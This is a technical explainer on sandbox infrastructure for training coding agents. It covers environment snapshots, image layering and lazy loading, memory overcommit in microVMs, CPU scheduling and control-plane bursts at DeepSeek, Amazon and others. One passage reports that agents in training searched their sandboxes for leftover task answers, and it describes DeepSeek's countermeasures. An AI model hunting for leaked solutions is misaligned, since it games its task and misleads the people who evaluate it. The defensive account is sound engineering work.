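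### Turning an agent's session into an environment

DeepSeek needs far more training environments than people could build by hand, so it has agents build them on DSec. An agent installs software and prepares the task interactively. At any point, it can call the pack_diff tool to save a disk snapshot containing only the changes from the starting image. DSec can then create new sandboxes from that snapshot without a separate image-building system.

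pack_diff doesn't save the contents of memory, so a new sandbox has to start any databases or other services the task needs. But leaving memory out avoids copying dead connections and the state of random-number generators. Keys, tokens and machine names saved on disk can still end up in every copy.

Environments built this way are also harder to reproduce. E2B builds templates from written instructions, while its snapshots contain whatever was in the sandbox when they were taken. An operator can rebuild a template with a newer library by changing one line of the instructions. To update a saved session, someone has to open it, make the change and save it again, and they may never know exactly how the original agent set it up.

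A session may also contain the answer to the task. The agent that builds an environment often needs the correct fix to check that the tests work, and agents in training have searched their sandboxes for such leftovers. DeepSeek therefore uses separate accounts for the agents that build environments and those that solve tasks, and it removes leftover data from the writable layer before packing. The building agents also follow rules meant to stop their environments from slowing down the shared system, and an internal platform checks each environment's quality before DeepSeek uses it for training or evaluation.

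## Getting each task's files into the sandbox

Every environment that DeepSeek's agents build adds more files to store and deliver. Huang and colleagues report that in one week in early 2026, the images and other environment files in active use on DSec totaled more than 130 terabytes. Each machine in their test cluster had 3.4 to 5.8 terabytes of local storage, so it could hold only a small fraction of those files.

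Keeping recently used images on each machine helps only if later sandboxes there need the same ones. Within a single DSec job, the median container image serves three sandboxes and the median microVM image serves one. If a scheduler spread three sandboxes at random over 160 machines, they would land on three different machines 98% of the time, and each machine would have to fetch the image.

Smaller projects have the same problem. *RepoForge* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts the average software-repair image at 1.4 gigabytes and each running container at about 7 gigabytes more, a figure it takes from an earlier training system called SkyRL. Running all 7,304 of its tasks at once would take about 61 terabytes. This is a worst case, because it ignores files that images share. SkyRL's setup also adds a server layer of 4 to 10 gigabytes to each image, which other systems may not need.

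### How images share files

An image consists of layers, each containing the files that one step of the build added or changed. A typical stack has Ubuntu at the bottom, then Python, then the project's dependencies and finally its code. Docker identifies each layer by a hash of its contents, so a machine stores a layer only once even if many images include it.

The Linux file system overlayfs combines the layers into one directory tree. If two layers contain a file with the same path, programs see the one in the higher layer. When an agent edits a file from the image, overlayfs first copies it into the sandbox's own writable layer. When the agent deletes a file, overlayfs adds a marker that hides the copy below. A hundred sandboxes can therefore share one copy of an image without affecting each other.

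The savings depend on which files go in which layer. Epoch AI, a research group, examined 2,290 SWE-bench images. Their individual sizes add up to 3,129 GiB (a GiB is about 7% more than a gigabyte), but counting each shared layer once gives 684 GiB. In one typical Django image, the top layer belonged to a single task and took up 330 megabytes, of which 291 were the project's Git history. Epoch AI moved the step that downloads the repository into a lower layer that many Django tasks share, and the top layer shrank to 40 megabytes. If all 850 Django tasks in SWE-bench resembled this one, their combined top layers would shrink from about 280 gigabytes to 34.

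Similar changes to other projects brought the whole collection down to 67 GiB. LogicStar's *How We Made SWE-Bench 50x Smaller* (2025) reports that also removing unnecessary files and compressing the result reduced the 500 images of SWE-bench Verified from 240 GiB to 5 GiB.

SWE-bench is an easy case for layer sharing because its tasks come from only 12 repositories. *CIR* (2026) reports that layer sharing saved 6.7% of the space in a benchmark set where only 11 of 255 layers were duplicates. Sharing small chunks of files instead of whole layers saved about 20%.

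Task designers can also save storage by having tasks share images. SWE-Gym gives each of its roughly 2,400 tasks a separate image and needs about 6 terabytes. Yuan and colleagues note that SWE-Mirror fits 60,000 tasks into about 100 gigabytes by reusing images. Chen and colleagues started from smaller base systems and merged two images whenever all the tests still passed, which put their 7,304 tasks on 937 images. These images average roughly 800 megabytes, but each serves about eight tasks, so storage comes to 102 megabytes per task.

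Poolside, an AI company with more than 800,000 repositories in its index, builds one revision of a repository in full and uses the result as the base for later revisions, according to Rowell and Kant's *Designing a world-class code execution environment*. Each later revision adds a thin layer with the files that changed.

Sharing environments between tasks takes work, and some tasks have little in common. *Change2Task* (2026) describes 900 coding tasks that run on 388 shared environments. Sharing cut storage costs from $270 to $78, but spending on automation and models more than doubled, so the total fell only from $1,917 to $1,710. The 100 tasks that involved moving code to a new programming interface needed 100 different environments.

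*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes a simpler approach that uses nine images for broad fields such as data science and security. Agents install anything else they need. This works when designers can write tasks to fit the images, but an old repository may need exact versions of its dependencies.

### Separating the system, the task and the tools

DSec divides an environment into three parts. The base image contains the operating system and general software, such as Ubuntu with Python 3.10. The workspace contains the task's repository and its dependencies. Toolkits contain programs that many tasks use, such as DeepSeek's agent harness. In the week that Huang and colleagues examined, containers used 11,266 base images and 102,171 workspaces, and the platform as a whole served 103 toolkits.

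Suppose a platform has three base images and 100 workspaces, and needs every combination. Packing each combination into a single image produces 300 images, and a security fix to two of the base images then requires 200 rebuilds. Keeping the base images and workspaces as separate layers reduces that to two rebuilds. In general, with N workspaces, separate layers reduce the number of rebuilds from order m × N to order m when upgrading m base images, and from order k × N to order k when upgrading k toolkits.

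The saving for base images is probably smaller in practice, because most workspaces don't need to run on every base. DSec had about nine container workspaces for each base image, so if each workspace used only one base, upgrading a base would require about nine rebuilds on average. The saving is larger for toolkits, because they change often and many tasks share them. If every container workspace included the agent harness, each new version of the harness would require 102,171 rebuilds instead of one.

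Upgrading the base image can break a workspace even when the two are stored as separate layers. The workspace may contain packages compiled for a library in the old image, so an operator should rerun the workspace's tests after an upgrade.

When DSec creates a container, it uses overlayfs to stack the base image at the bottom, the workspace above it and the toolkits on top. This took about 30 lines of new code in Docker. Mounting a host directory at the right path would not work as well, because it would hide any files the base image already had there. A read-only directory would also break tools that write to their own folders, as Python does when it saves compiled files.

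Another common method is to send the workspace and toolkits as a compressed archive and unpack it in every sandbox. Huang and colleagues compared this with mounting the same files as layers in EROFS, a read-only Linux file system. EROFS can decompress only the part of a file that a program reads, while a compressed archive has to be unpacked from the beginning. They replaced the model with a recorded sequence of commands so that both runs did the same work.

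The run with mounted layers took 45 minutes, compared with 79 for the run that unpacked archives. Unpacking wrote about 5.5 times as much data to disk during setup. This result applies when many sandboxes start together on busy machines. A few sandboxes unpacking small archives would lose much less time.

### Loading files when a program needs them

Layers reduce the number of copies, but Docker normally downloads and unpacks all of an image's layers before it starts a container. Thompson, Mesard and colleagues (2026), in *Seekable OCI*, timed this for a 1.3-gigabyte image of a Python web service. Downloading took about 14 seconds, unpacking took about 5, and smaller steps brought the total to 20. The service needed only about 80 megabytes of the image's files to start.

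Sandboxes for coding tasks also leave most of their image data unread. Huang and colleagues measured the share of image data that sandboxes accessed while running, and the last column is calculated from that share.

| Main language in the image | Image size | Share read | Amount read |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 4.9 GB | 8.7% | 0.4 GB |
| Go | 4.1 GB | 13.3% | 0.5 GB |
| Java | 12.1 GB | 9.2% | 1.1 GB |
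| JavaScript | 9.6 GB | 4.2% | 0.4 GB |
| Python | 6.0 GB | 6.0% | 0.4 GB |

On-demand loading, also called lazy loading, starts the container first and fetches parts of files as programs read them. Amazon's version, SOCI, works with existing images. It scans each compressed layer once and builds an index of where each file is. The index also stores the data needed to start decompressing from points in the middle of the layer. When a program opens a file that isn't on the machine yet, SOCI looks it up in the index, then downloads and decompresses the section that contains it.

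SOCI cut the wait for the web service's image from 20 seconds to about 2.8. The overall time saved depends on how much of the image the program then reads. In a test with a 1-gigabyte image, a program that read 5% of the files was ready after 3.4 seconds, compared with 16.6 for an ordinary download. The two methods took equally long when the program read about 80% of the files. When it read everything, on-demand loading was slower, at 20.1 seconds, because it made many separate requests. For the images in the table, the share read is far below 80%.

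As with restored snapshots, part of the delay moves into the first commands. Thompson and colleagues measured a median of 4.6 milliseconds per fetch over an open connection, so a command that reads 100 new files one after another would take about half a second longer.

The sandbox also depends on remote storage for longer. If SOCI loses its connection completely, the container fails after 30 seconds. SOCI downloads the rest of the image in the background to reduce the time the sandbox depends on that connection. The system in *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a report on training a language model, does the same for images with unusual dependencies. Background downloading makes the sandbox available sooner, but the machine still downloads the whole image.

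DSec fetches only what sandboxes read, which reduces the total traffic as well. It keeps the images on 3FS, DeepSeek's distributed file system, which spreads data over tens of storage servers. 3FS handles large reads quickly but small, scattered ones poorly, so DSec avoids sending it small requests:

- Sandboxes write to the machine's local disk, because agents produce many small writes, such as log entries.
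- Each machine downloads the image's metadata (file names, sizes and locations) in advance, so listing a directory doesn't require the network.
- The Linux kernel reads ahead in a file and combines neighboring requests into larger ones.

Mounting dozens of layers for each container would also take time, so DSec merges neighboring layers in advance, up to a size limit such as 3 gigabytes. Merging all the layers would make mounting fastest, but images would then have fewer layers to share.

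Huang and colleagues tested the design by starting 8,192 containers on ten machines, using a real evaluation job with large and varied images.

| Method | Time to finish all tasks | Disk writes per machine |
|---|---|---|
| Images already on the machine | about 35 minutes | about 600 GB |
| On-demand loading from 3FS | about 35 minutes | about 700 GB |
| Full download from an image registry | over 60 minutes | over 1,600 GB |

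On-demand loading reduced disk writes by about 57%. With every image already in place, the tasks wrote about 600 gigabytes per machine. Delivering the images added about 100 gigabytes with on-demand loading, compared with 1,000 for full downloads. With full downloads, containers were also slow to start for the first 20 minutes.

The two methods also fetched their data from different places, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of reading less from the benefit of 3FS's speed. A company might gain less if its storage system is slower, or if its full downloads take less time because its registry is faster or its machines share downloaded layers directly.

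Data that a machine fetches on demand can accumulate on its disk. *Why Kubernetes Cannot Contain a Full Lazy-Pulling Cache* (2026) reports an audit of the source code of SOCI and Nydus, another widely used on-demand loader. Neither limits the disk space its cache uses, although one mode of Nydus leaves this to the Linux kernel. On a machine that runs thousands of different images, an operator would have to monitor and clear the cache.

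Images that few sandboxes use within one job can still be useful across many jobs. DeepSeek found that a deduplicated 30-terabyte collection contained all the image files needed by 70% of container tasks. It keeps a copy in the cloud and sends some of those tasks to rented machines when its own are more than 80% busy.

### Why microVMs need a different disk format

For a container, the host can assemble the layers and provide the finished directory tree. A Firecracker guest cannot open the host's directories, so the host has to provide the layers as virtual disks.

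DSec attaches base images and toolkits as read-only EROFS disks, and the guest combines them with overlayfs. Docker inside a microVM cannot keep its data on such an overlayfs stack, so it needs a separate writable disk.

DSec provides writable disks in the OverlayBD format, which stacks layers of changed disk blocks instead of changed files. The guest gets a normal disk with ext4, a standard Linux file system. The host fetches missing blocks from 3FS and saves new ones locally. The format also supports DSec's disk snapshots.

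The disadvantage of ext4 is that it mixes its metadata with the file data, so the host can't easily download all the metadata in advance. Looking up a file may therefore take several small reads from 3FS. To make fewer of these reads, DSec fetches 256 kilobytes at a time and keeps them on the local disk. When the guest reads a 4-kilobyte block, the host also fetches the 63 blocks around it, which the guest may need next.

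### When ordinary downloads are enough

Amazon's *Sandman* downloads images in the ordinary way and keeps them on each machine's local SSDs until space runs short. Yan and colleagues decided against on-demand loading because it would have required installing extra storage software on every machine in a cluster they share with other teams.

Grading sandboxes with compressed images of 1.3 to 8.4 gigabytes took a median of 17.4 seconds to create when the machine had to download the image and 4.1 seconds when it already had it. These figures come from records of normal operation rather than a controlled experiment, but the difference remained in comparisons of sandboxes with the same image or on the same machine. The 17.4-second median is probably too low because it leaves out 359 sandboxes that had longer downloads but no grading records.

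A 13-second difference is small for a sandbox that runs for 15 minutes, but some downloads take much longer. In a check of 280 tasks, Yan and colleagues allowed each sandbox 120 seconds to become ready, including the download. Nine tasks ended without a grading result, so the team made the limit adjustable for each job.

Local caches suit Amazon's workload because its training runs used only 24 to 88 images each and repeated the same tasks many times. The largest group of runs created about 1.87 million sandboxes from 88 images. If each of the cluster's 378 sandbox machines had downloaded every image once, that would have been about 33,000 downloads, or fewer than one for every 50 sandboxes. Machines that deleted images to free space would have had to download some again.

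Ordinary downloads are enough when the images fit on local disks and each machine will use them repeatedly, as in a project that trains on a few hundred tasks. They are less useful for a single short run on a large cluster, where many machines may use an image only once. On-demand loading is worth the extra software when the collection is too large for local disks and most images serve only a few sandboxes. An operator can also use both approaches. The *INTELLECT-3* system loads specialized images on demand and keeps sandboxes with standard Python images already running.

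## Fitting many sandboxes on one machine

Besides its files, a sandbox needs processor time and memory, and Amazon's *Sandman* reserves the full amount of both for each sandbox. Yan and colleagues give each sandbox 2 virtual CPUs and 8 gigabytes of memory. One type of server they use has 96 virtual CPUs and 192 gigabytes of memory. After the server's own software takes its share, the remaining CPUs could support 46 sandboxes, but the remaining memory can support only 21. Those 21 reserve 42 virtual CPUs, so more than half of the server's virtual CPUs run no sandbox.

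Even the reserved capacity is mostly idle. In a sample of 198, sandboxes used an average of 10.5% of the CPU and 1.9% of the memory they requested. At that rate, a sandbox with 8 gigabytes of memory would use about 150 megabytes, and all 21 together would use roughly 3 of the server's 192 gigabytes.

DeepSeek's platform, DSec, overcommits its machines, allocating sandboxes more CPU and memory in total than a machine has, because few of them use their full share at once. Each machine accepts a new sandbox if it has enough capacity free at that moment, regardless of how much is already allocated.

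DSec's machines average about 1.5 terabytes of memory, eight times as much as Amazon's server, so *Sandman*'s rule would put about 168 sandboxes on each. Huang and colleagues have run 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine, about 19 and 5 times that number. If every container had requested 4 gigabytes, as in DeepSeek's sample request, the requests would have totaled almost 13 terabytes. On an ordinary day, the peaks on one production machine were lower, at 1,048 containers and 524 microVMs.

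### Why memory usually runs out first

Most of the CPU that DSec's sandboxes request is idle at any moment, so it is easy to share. Memory is harder to share because an agent keeps occupying it while waiting for the model, and can suddenly need much more.

In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded jumps in memory use while Claude Code worked on 144 software-repair tasks. The agent program took about 185 megabytes. Running tests or installing packages raised the total to between 500 megabytes and 2 gigabytes, often for only a second or two. In the most extreme task, which involved a medical-imaging library, memory peaked at 4,060 megabytes, 15.4 times its average of 264.

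No fixed memory limit suits a task like that. Reserving 4 gigabytes leaves more than 90% of the memory unused on average, while a limit near the average would make the kernel kill the tests. Past runs are also a poor basis for setting a limit. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, the agent took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and wrote three different solutions.

One estimate is that a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory could hold 32 to 64 agents if it reserved each one's peak memory, and that its 24 processor cores would then be less than 36% busy. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) points out that this estimate is based on agents running one at a time. In its own tests, which varied the load, the limiting resource depended on the kind of task and on how many agents ran together. Memory is the usual limit for software repair, but agents that spend their time compiling or timing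 programs can run out of CPU first.

### Two ways microVMs waste memory

Containers can share one cached copy of a file in memory, but each microVM's kernel keeps its own cache. When a microVM reads a file from its virtual disk, both the host and the microVM may cache the data. If 100 microVMs read the same 300 megabytes of Python libraries, the machine could hold 101 copies, or about 30 gigabytes.

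MicroVMs also keep memory they no longer need. Fuchsia's *0201 reclaim guest vm memory*, a design document for a Google operating system, explains that the host supplies physical memory only when the guest first accesses it. That memory then stays assigned to the guest. When a test run ends, the guest's kernel marks the memory as free for its own programs, but the host still counts it as in use. A microVM that needed 2 gigabytes for ten seconds may therefore occupy 2 gigabytes until the operator deletes it. Little forces the guest to clear out old cached files either, because its memory limit is usually far above what it needs.

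### Sharing files and returning free memory

DSec avoids most of the duplicate caching with a virtual device called virtio-pmem, which presents a disk file to the guest as if it were a block of memory. A Linux feature called DAX then lets the guest's programs use the host's cached copy without copying it into guest memory, so every microVM with the same base image can share one copy. Sharing suits DSec because in one week its microVMs used only two base images, along with 53,590 separate workspaces.

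The guest has to keep a 64-byte record for every 4-kilobyte page of the device, even for pages it never reads, so the records take up guest memory equal to 1/64 of the device's size. A 3-gigabyte image needs less than 50 megabytes for them, but a 128-gigabyte disk needs 2 gigabytes. If 800 microVMs each had such a disk, the records would take 1.6 terabytes, more memory than the machine has.

The first read of each page can also be slow because the program may have to wait while the host fetches the data and maps it. An ordinary virtual disk can read ahead and combine requests. DSec therefore uses virtio-pmem only for read-only base images and toolkits.

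For larger, writable disks, it reclaims memory from inside the guest:

1. A Linux tool called DAMON samples which pages the guest has used recently and finds cached file data that has gone untouched for a set time.
2. The guest's kernel evicts that data and merges neighboring free pages into larger blocks.
3. A feature called free-page reporting tells the host about free blocks of at least 2 megabytes, and the host takes back the physical memory behind them.

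The guest's memory limit stays the same. If a program later needs one of those blocks, the host supplies new memory when the program touches it. DAMON helps because free pages scattered among used ones rarely form a 2-megabyte block by themselves.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on a real training workload in Firecracker. Sharing file data cut peak memory by 40.2%. Eviction and reporting cut memory use over the whole run by 21.2% but hardly changed the peak, probably because DAMON evicts data only after it has gone unused for a while. Using both methods gave the lowest overall memory use.

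Sharing file data also raised peak CPU use from 26.5% to 41.4%, possibly because of the slower first reads. Operators short of CPU may do better with eviction and reporting alone.

### Tide: reclaiming memory while the agent waits

DAMON can only estimate from past use which data the guest will need again, but the harness can detect exactly when it starts waiting for the model and when a tool has finished. *Tide*, a research system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University published in September 2026, passes this timing information to the host. It is designed for microVMs that contain both the harness and the agent's tools.

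*Tide* puts the harness in one region of guest memory, called an arena, and gives most tool calls their own arenas, but not quick commands such as listing a folder. Each arena consists of whole 2-megabyte blocks, so the host can reclaim one arena without disturbing the others.

A small program called Anchor runs outside the arenas and relays the harness's model requests and tool calls. After relaying a model request, Anchor waits briefly in case the answer comes quickly. If it doesn't, Anchor freezes the harness and has the host move the harness's memory to disk. When the model finishes reasoning and begins its answer, Anchor can have the host start loading the memory back.

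Nothing will use a tool's private memory after the tool finishes, so Anchor keeps the tool's output and the host discards the rest of the arena without writing it to disk.

The researchers compared *Tide* with ordinary Firecracker microVMs that already used free-page reporting. They replayed one recorded attempt by each of three coding agents at each of six terminal tasks.

| Coding agent | Change in memory use over the run | Change in running time |
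|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | −45.3% | +5.1% |
| OpenClaude | −41.0% | +1.1% |
| Codex | −34.2% | +1.9% |

The percentages exclude the memory that each microVM occupied when the replay began, so the saving as a share of the whole microVM would be smaller. The tools in these tasks used little memory, which suggests that most of the saving came from moving the idle harness to disk. *Sandman* runs its harness outside the sandbox, so it would gain much less.

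An operator would also have to modify the harness, the guest's kernel and Firecracker. The experiment doesn't show how *Tide* performs when hundreds of microVMs write to the same disk at once, as they would on a densely packed machine.

### Sharing processors between urgent and background work

Most agents can wait a moment for a processor, but some tasks have strict time limits, such as a game in which the agent must move within a few seconds. DSec labels the sandboxes for these tasks latency-sensitive and the others best-effort. It runs best-effort sandboxes under a Linux setting called SCHED_IDLE, so they give up the processor whenever a latency-sensitive sandbox has work ready to run.

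This doesn't solve the problem on processors with hyper-threading, because best-effort work on one half of a core still competes with a latency-sensitive sandbox on the other half for the circuits that do the calculations. DSec therefore also uses core scheduling, which keeps best-effort work off one half of a core while a latency-sensitive sandbox is using the other. The unused half may then be idle, which wastes some of the machine's capacity.

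Huang and colleagues measured the effect with a chess program. When background work took up half of the machine's capacity, each step of the program took 45.2% longer than without it. SCHED_IDLE alone improved this by at most 3.4%. Adding core scheduling reduced the slowdown to 17.3%. The remaining delay, which DeepSeek considers tolerable, comes mainly from lower clock speeds on a busy processor and from competition for cache and memory bandwidth.

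### When too many sandboxes are busy at once

Overcommit works only while sandboxes are busy at different times. If many start heavy commands at the same time, a shortage of CPU slows them all down, which can change the result of any task that involves timing.

In *TideSand*, a project unrelated to *Tide*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) showed this with AlgoTune, a benchmark in which agents try to make algorithms run faster. They scored the same finished programs once on a machine that reserved full resources and once on an overcommitted one. Across 32 tasks, overcommit changed the scores by an average of +77%, with some rising and others falling. Repeating the test with full reservations changed them by only 1%. An agent that relies on such measurements could easily keep a slower program.

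TideSand overcommits the machine but controls when heavy commands start. It relays the model's responses to the agent and holds back any response that would start a heavy command until the machine has room. To the agent, the delay looks like a slow model. Once the command starts, it runs at nearly its normal speed. TideSand uses the sandbox's last three heavy commands to predict how much CPU the next one will need, and it tries to keep total CPU use below 70%.

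When memory runs short, TideSand moves the memory of waiting sandboxes to disk and loads it back before delivering the model's response. If the machine still becomes overloaded, TideSand can return a few sandboxes to a checkpoint and run their commands again later. Fewer than 0.5% of commands had to be rerun this way.

With TideSand, AlgoTune scores fell by 4% on average. Across three benchmarks and two models, the machine completed 3.8 to 10 times as many commands per hour as it did with full reservations. The gain is this large partly because these tasks reserve many resources. An AlgoTune sandbox reserves 8 CPUs, so with full reservations the test machine could hold only seven at a time.

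A shortage of memory is more dangerous than a shortage of CPU, because slowing a sandbox down doesn't free the memory it already holds. In *TenonAgent*, Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026) ran agents in Firecracker microVMs on hosts with 8 to 16 gigabytes of memory. When they started the microVMs without any control over memory, only 20–70% of attempts succeeded.

The TenonAgent system predicts how much memory each command will need and delays commands that wouldn't fit. When memory runs low, it deletes idle sandboxes and rebuilds them from saved files before their next command. It keeps any sandbox with a background server or an open shell session, because their state exists only in memory. In live runs on SWE-bench, a sandbox could be safely deleted in 93.4% of the pauses between commands. Deleting and rebuilding a sandbox took about 2 seconds on average.

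With TenonAgent, every attempt in the Firecracker tests succeeded. In another test, it completed every task in a burst whose combined peak memory was 8.6 times the host's memory. TenonAgent kept some of those tasks waiting, so the machine never ran them all at once.

An operator can also create a shortage by taking back too much memory. In an older technique called ballooning, a driver inside the guest claims an amount of memory set by the host and hands it over. This leaves the guest with less memory to use, whereas free-page reporting returns only memory that the guest isn't using.

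In the forum thread *Virtio-balloon overcommit causing severe memory thrashing on 8-CPU / 8GB Firecracker VMs*, a customer of the cloud company Fly.io described a balloon that had taken about 80% of an 8-gigabyte microVM's memory, leaving 1.4 gigabytes. The customer's program needed about 325 megabytes, but it also relied on cached files, which brought the total to around 2 gigabytes. The guest kept evicting those files from memory and reading them again. It read about 2 terabytes in two hours, and some requests took 30 to 100 seconds. A similar microVM with about 550 megabytes more to spare kept working normally. Fly.io's staff replied that they were testing ballooning on some hosts and were still adjusting it.

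### What higher density is worth

Yan and colleagues estimate that the sandboxes for *Sandman*'s training runs cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs. The runs used 3.30 to 3.75 hours of sandbox time for every GPU-hour. Amazon's list price for eight Nvidia B200 GPUs is $160.65 an hour, or about $20 per GPU.

The server described earlier costs $4.75 an hour. A sandbox reserves 1/48 of its CPUs and 1/24 of its memory, so its share of the price is about 10 cents an hour based on CPU, or 20 cents based on memory. At those rates, the sandboxes for one GPU-hour cost between 33 and 74 cents. Adding 2–7% for repeated tests and evaluation gives the published range.

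The upper end is more realistic, because memory fills up first. If the cost of a whole server were split among 21 sandboxes, the top of the range would rise to about 4.5%.

At 4% of GPU spending, the sandboxes for a training run with a $1 million GPU bill cost $40,000. Fitting twice as many on each machine would save $20,000. If the crowding made training take 2% longer, the extra GPU time would cancel the saving. *Sandman*'s full reservations waste a lot of hardware, but at these prices they are a reasonable choice.

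Amazon could save money more safely by requesting less memory. If each sandbox had 4 gigabytes instead of 8, the number that fit in a machine's memory would be close to the 46 that its CPUs allow. The jumps in memory use that Zheng and colleagues recorded suggest that a few tasks would still need more, so an operator should check peak use for each repository before lowering its memory limit.

Density matters more when the number of machines is fixed. At 168 sandboxes per machine, DSec would have needed roughly 2,260 machines for its peak load instead of about 160. With 4 gigabytes reserved per sandbox, it would have needed about 1,130. Without overcommit, DeepSeek would have to buy many more machines or run much smaller batches.

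The cost of sandboxes also matters more when a company pays for a model by the token instead of keeping GPUs running for training. Li and colleagues ran three OpenAI models on a set of terminal tasks and added up the cost of the model and the sandboxes. CPU and memory for the sandboxes made up 16.4% of the total with GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% with GPT-6 Luna. With GPT-6 Luna, halving the cost of the sandboxes would reduce the total by 37%.

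## Creating thousands of sandboxes at once, and what delay costs training

A training job has to wait for each sandbox to start and for each command to return. These delays are short, but a large training run repeats them millions of times. They matter mainly when they leave GPUs idle.

### The Rollout Infrastructure Tax

Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add up the time that the sandbox system contributes to one rollout:

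infrastructure time = creation + readiness + the sum of the delays for all actions + orchestration

Creation is the time needed to set up a new environment, and readiness is the further wait until the first command can run. Orchestration is the time taken by the control plane, which is the set of services that accept requests, place sandboxes on machines, track them and delete them. The formula leaves out the time spent generating the model's responses and computing rewards.

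The creation and readiness delays occur once per rollout, but the action delay occurs with every command. A system that starts slowly but runs commands quickly may therefore suit long rollouts but not short ones.

The researchers all work for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes. They compared single containers, cloud virtual machines, hosted sandboxes, and containers managed by Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across a cluster. They ran the same commands 100 times on each system, without tuning such as loading images in advance.

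With a trivial command, the slowest system, the cloud virtual machine, took up to 110 times as long to get from request to result as the fastest, the hosted sandbox. In a heavier test, which also cloned a small Python library, applied a fix and ran the tests, the virtual machine took only 1.9 times as long as the hosted sandbox because the work itself took up most of the time.

For a rollout of 150 actions, the fastest system took 23.4 seconds and the slowest 42.5. Graviet and colleagues multiply these times by one million to project the total for a million rollouts, which is 6,495 worker-hours for the fastest system and 11,811 for the slowest, a difference of 5,316. (The rounded times give slightly different totals.) Over a million rollouts, one extra second per rollout adds 278 worker-hours, and an extra 10 milliseconds per action adds 417.

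Slow sandboxes are expensive only if they hold up the GPUs, because sandbox time itself is cheap. At the 10 to 20 cents an hour that a sandbox costs in Amazon's training service, the 5,316 hours would cost between about $530 and $1,060. If each of the million rollouts lasted 15 minutes, and the job used GPUs in the same proportion as Amazon's runs, the GPUs would cost about $1.4 million.

### From a request to a usable sandbox

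A burst of requests can overload a control plane long before the machines run out of processors or memory. Amazon's *Sandman* runs on a Kubernetes cluster shared with other teams, and Yan and colleagues documented problems at nearly every step between a request and a working sandbox.

Before accepting a request, the cluster sends it through admission webhooks, small services that check or modify it. An early evaluation job sent its requests as fast as it could, which disrupted admission for Amazon's own training and for other teams' jobs. Later, across 35 training runs, about 9% of attempts to start an agent session failed because of the sandbox system. Yan and colleagues attribute 99.5% of those failures to webhooks that the cluster could not reach.

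*Sandman*'s provider, the part of the service that runs inside a training job, now sends at most 20 creation requests per second. If the cluster rejects one, the provider retries up to 30 times, with random delays so that the retries don't all arrive together. The team also increased the number of webhook servers from one to three. In a later test with small sandboxes, none of 38,377 requests failed with an admission error. But the load and the sandboxes were different, so the test doesn't show how much each change helped. Each provider has its own limit, so several jobs that start together can still overload the cluster.

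Once the cluster accepts a request, its scheduler chooses a machine, which assigns the sandbox a network address. Each machine keeps only a small supply of addresses ready, so a machine that receives many sandboxes at once can run short even when the cluster has plenty of room. *Sandman* therefore has the scheduler spread sandboxes evenly across machines.

Yan and colleagues tested this with two batches of 1,000 sandboxes on 375 machines, created at 10 per second.

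| | Default scheduling | Spreading |
|---|---|---|
| Most sandboxes placed on one machine | 65 | 3 |
| Sandboxes that failed to get an address at first | 254 | 0 |
| Time within which 99% were ready | 57 seconds | 8 seconds |

All 2,000 sandboxes eventually started. Spreading them across machines had a drawback, because 263 machines had to download the image, while default scheduling used machines that already had it. The researchers ran the test only once and always spread the first batch, so changes in the cluster between batches may explain part of the difference.

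A running sandbox may not be able to receive commands immediately. An earlier version of the system gave every sandbox a Kubernetes Service, a stable network name that forwards traffic to it. The first command to an already running sandbox took a median of 2.3 seconds to succeed, because the cluster had to set up the forwarding. When agents connected directly to the sandbox's address, the first command took 0.05 seconds.

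By default, Kubernetes also gives every new container environment variables describing every Service in its group. On this cluster, each container got about 23,400 variables, most of them from another team's Services. Turning the feature off made commands faster.

### Sandboxes that outlive their callers

A training job may stop waiting for a sandbox after the cluster has already accepted the request. The sandbox then starts but goes unused, and if the job has retried, a second one starts too. In one stress test, Yan and colleagues found at least 4,181 more running sandboxes than agents that could use them. Kubernetes removed 5,904 leftover sandboxes only when the test ended.

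To prevent this, the provider keeps handling each request after the caller has left. It waits for the sandbox to finish starting, then deletes it or saves it for a later request. If the cluster returns an error, the provider checks whether the cluster created a sandbox anyway. Two jobs can choose the same name, so each request carries a unique identifier, and the provider deletes the sandbox only if the identifier matches. A simpler design, which deleted the named sandbox after any error, deleted someone else's sandbox in all 40 trials.

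The provider also repeats a delete request until the cluster confirms it. If the whole training job crashes, the provider crashes too. Kubernetes then removes the job's remaining sandboxes because their records list the job as their owner.

Deleting sandboxes can also overload a control plane. Before building *Sandman*, the team used a hosted Amazon service that allowed 30 stop requests per second. When many rollouts ended together, stop requests reached about 117 per second and some rollouts timed out. The rate was this high partly because clients tried to stop the same sandbox 8 to 13 times.

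### How DSec places a burst

DeepSeek built its own control plane for DSec. Huang and colleagues describe a placement service that first rules out machines that are unhealthy or lack the right hardware. It then picks a few of the rest at random and chooses the least loaded.

The placement service's information is always slightly out of date, so sending each request to the least loaded machine in the whole cluster could overload that machine. If 1,000 requests arrived before the next update and every copy of the service chose the same machine, it would receive all of them. If the service instead chose from a random sample of three of the 160 machines for each request, any one machine would appear in fewer than 2% of samples and would receive, on average, at most about 19 of the 1,000 requests. Each copy of the service also adds its own recent placements to its information about the cluster.

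If the chosen machine is short of resources, it rejects the sandbox and DSec picks another. This lets several copies of the placement service work without coordinating, and a copy that restarts can recover its information about the machines by querying them again. Each sandbox's identifier contains the name of its machine, so any entry server can forward a command without looking up the machine in a central database. DSec also deletes a sandbox when its set lifetime runs out, which removes any that callers have abandoned.

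DSec creates more than 5,000 sandboxes per second. The fastest of *Sandman*'s 10,000-sandbox bursts averaged about 42 per second. The two numbers are hard to compare, because Yan and colleagues measured the time until a command succeeded in each sandbox and used a quarter as many machines as DSec. But a shared Kubernetes cluster clearly limits how fast a training job can start, and DeepSeek avoided that limit by writing and maintaining its own services.

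### Ten thousand requests at once

Yan and colleagues compared *Sandman* with three open-source systems. Two of them, agent-sandbox and OpenSandbox, create containers through Kubernetes, as *Sandman* does. CubeSandbox, from Tencent, restores microVMs from snapshots.

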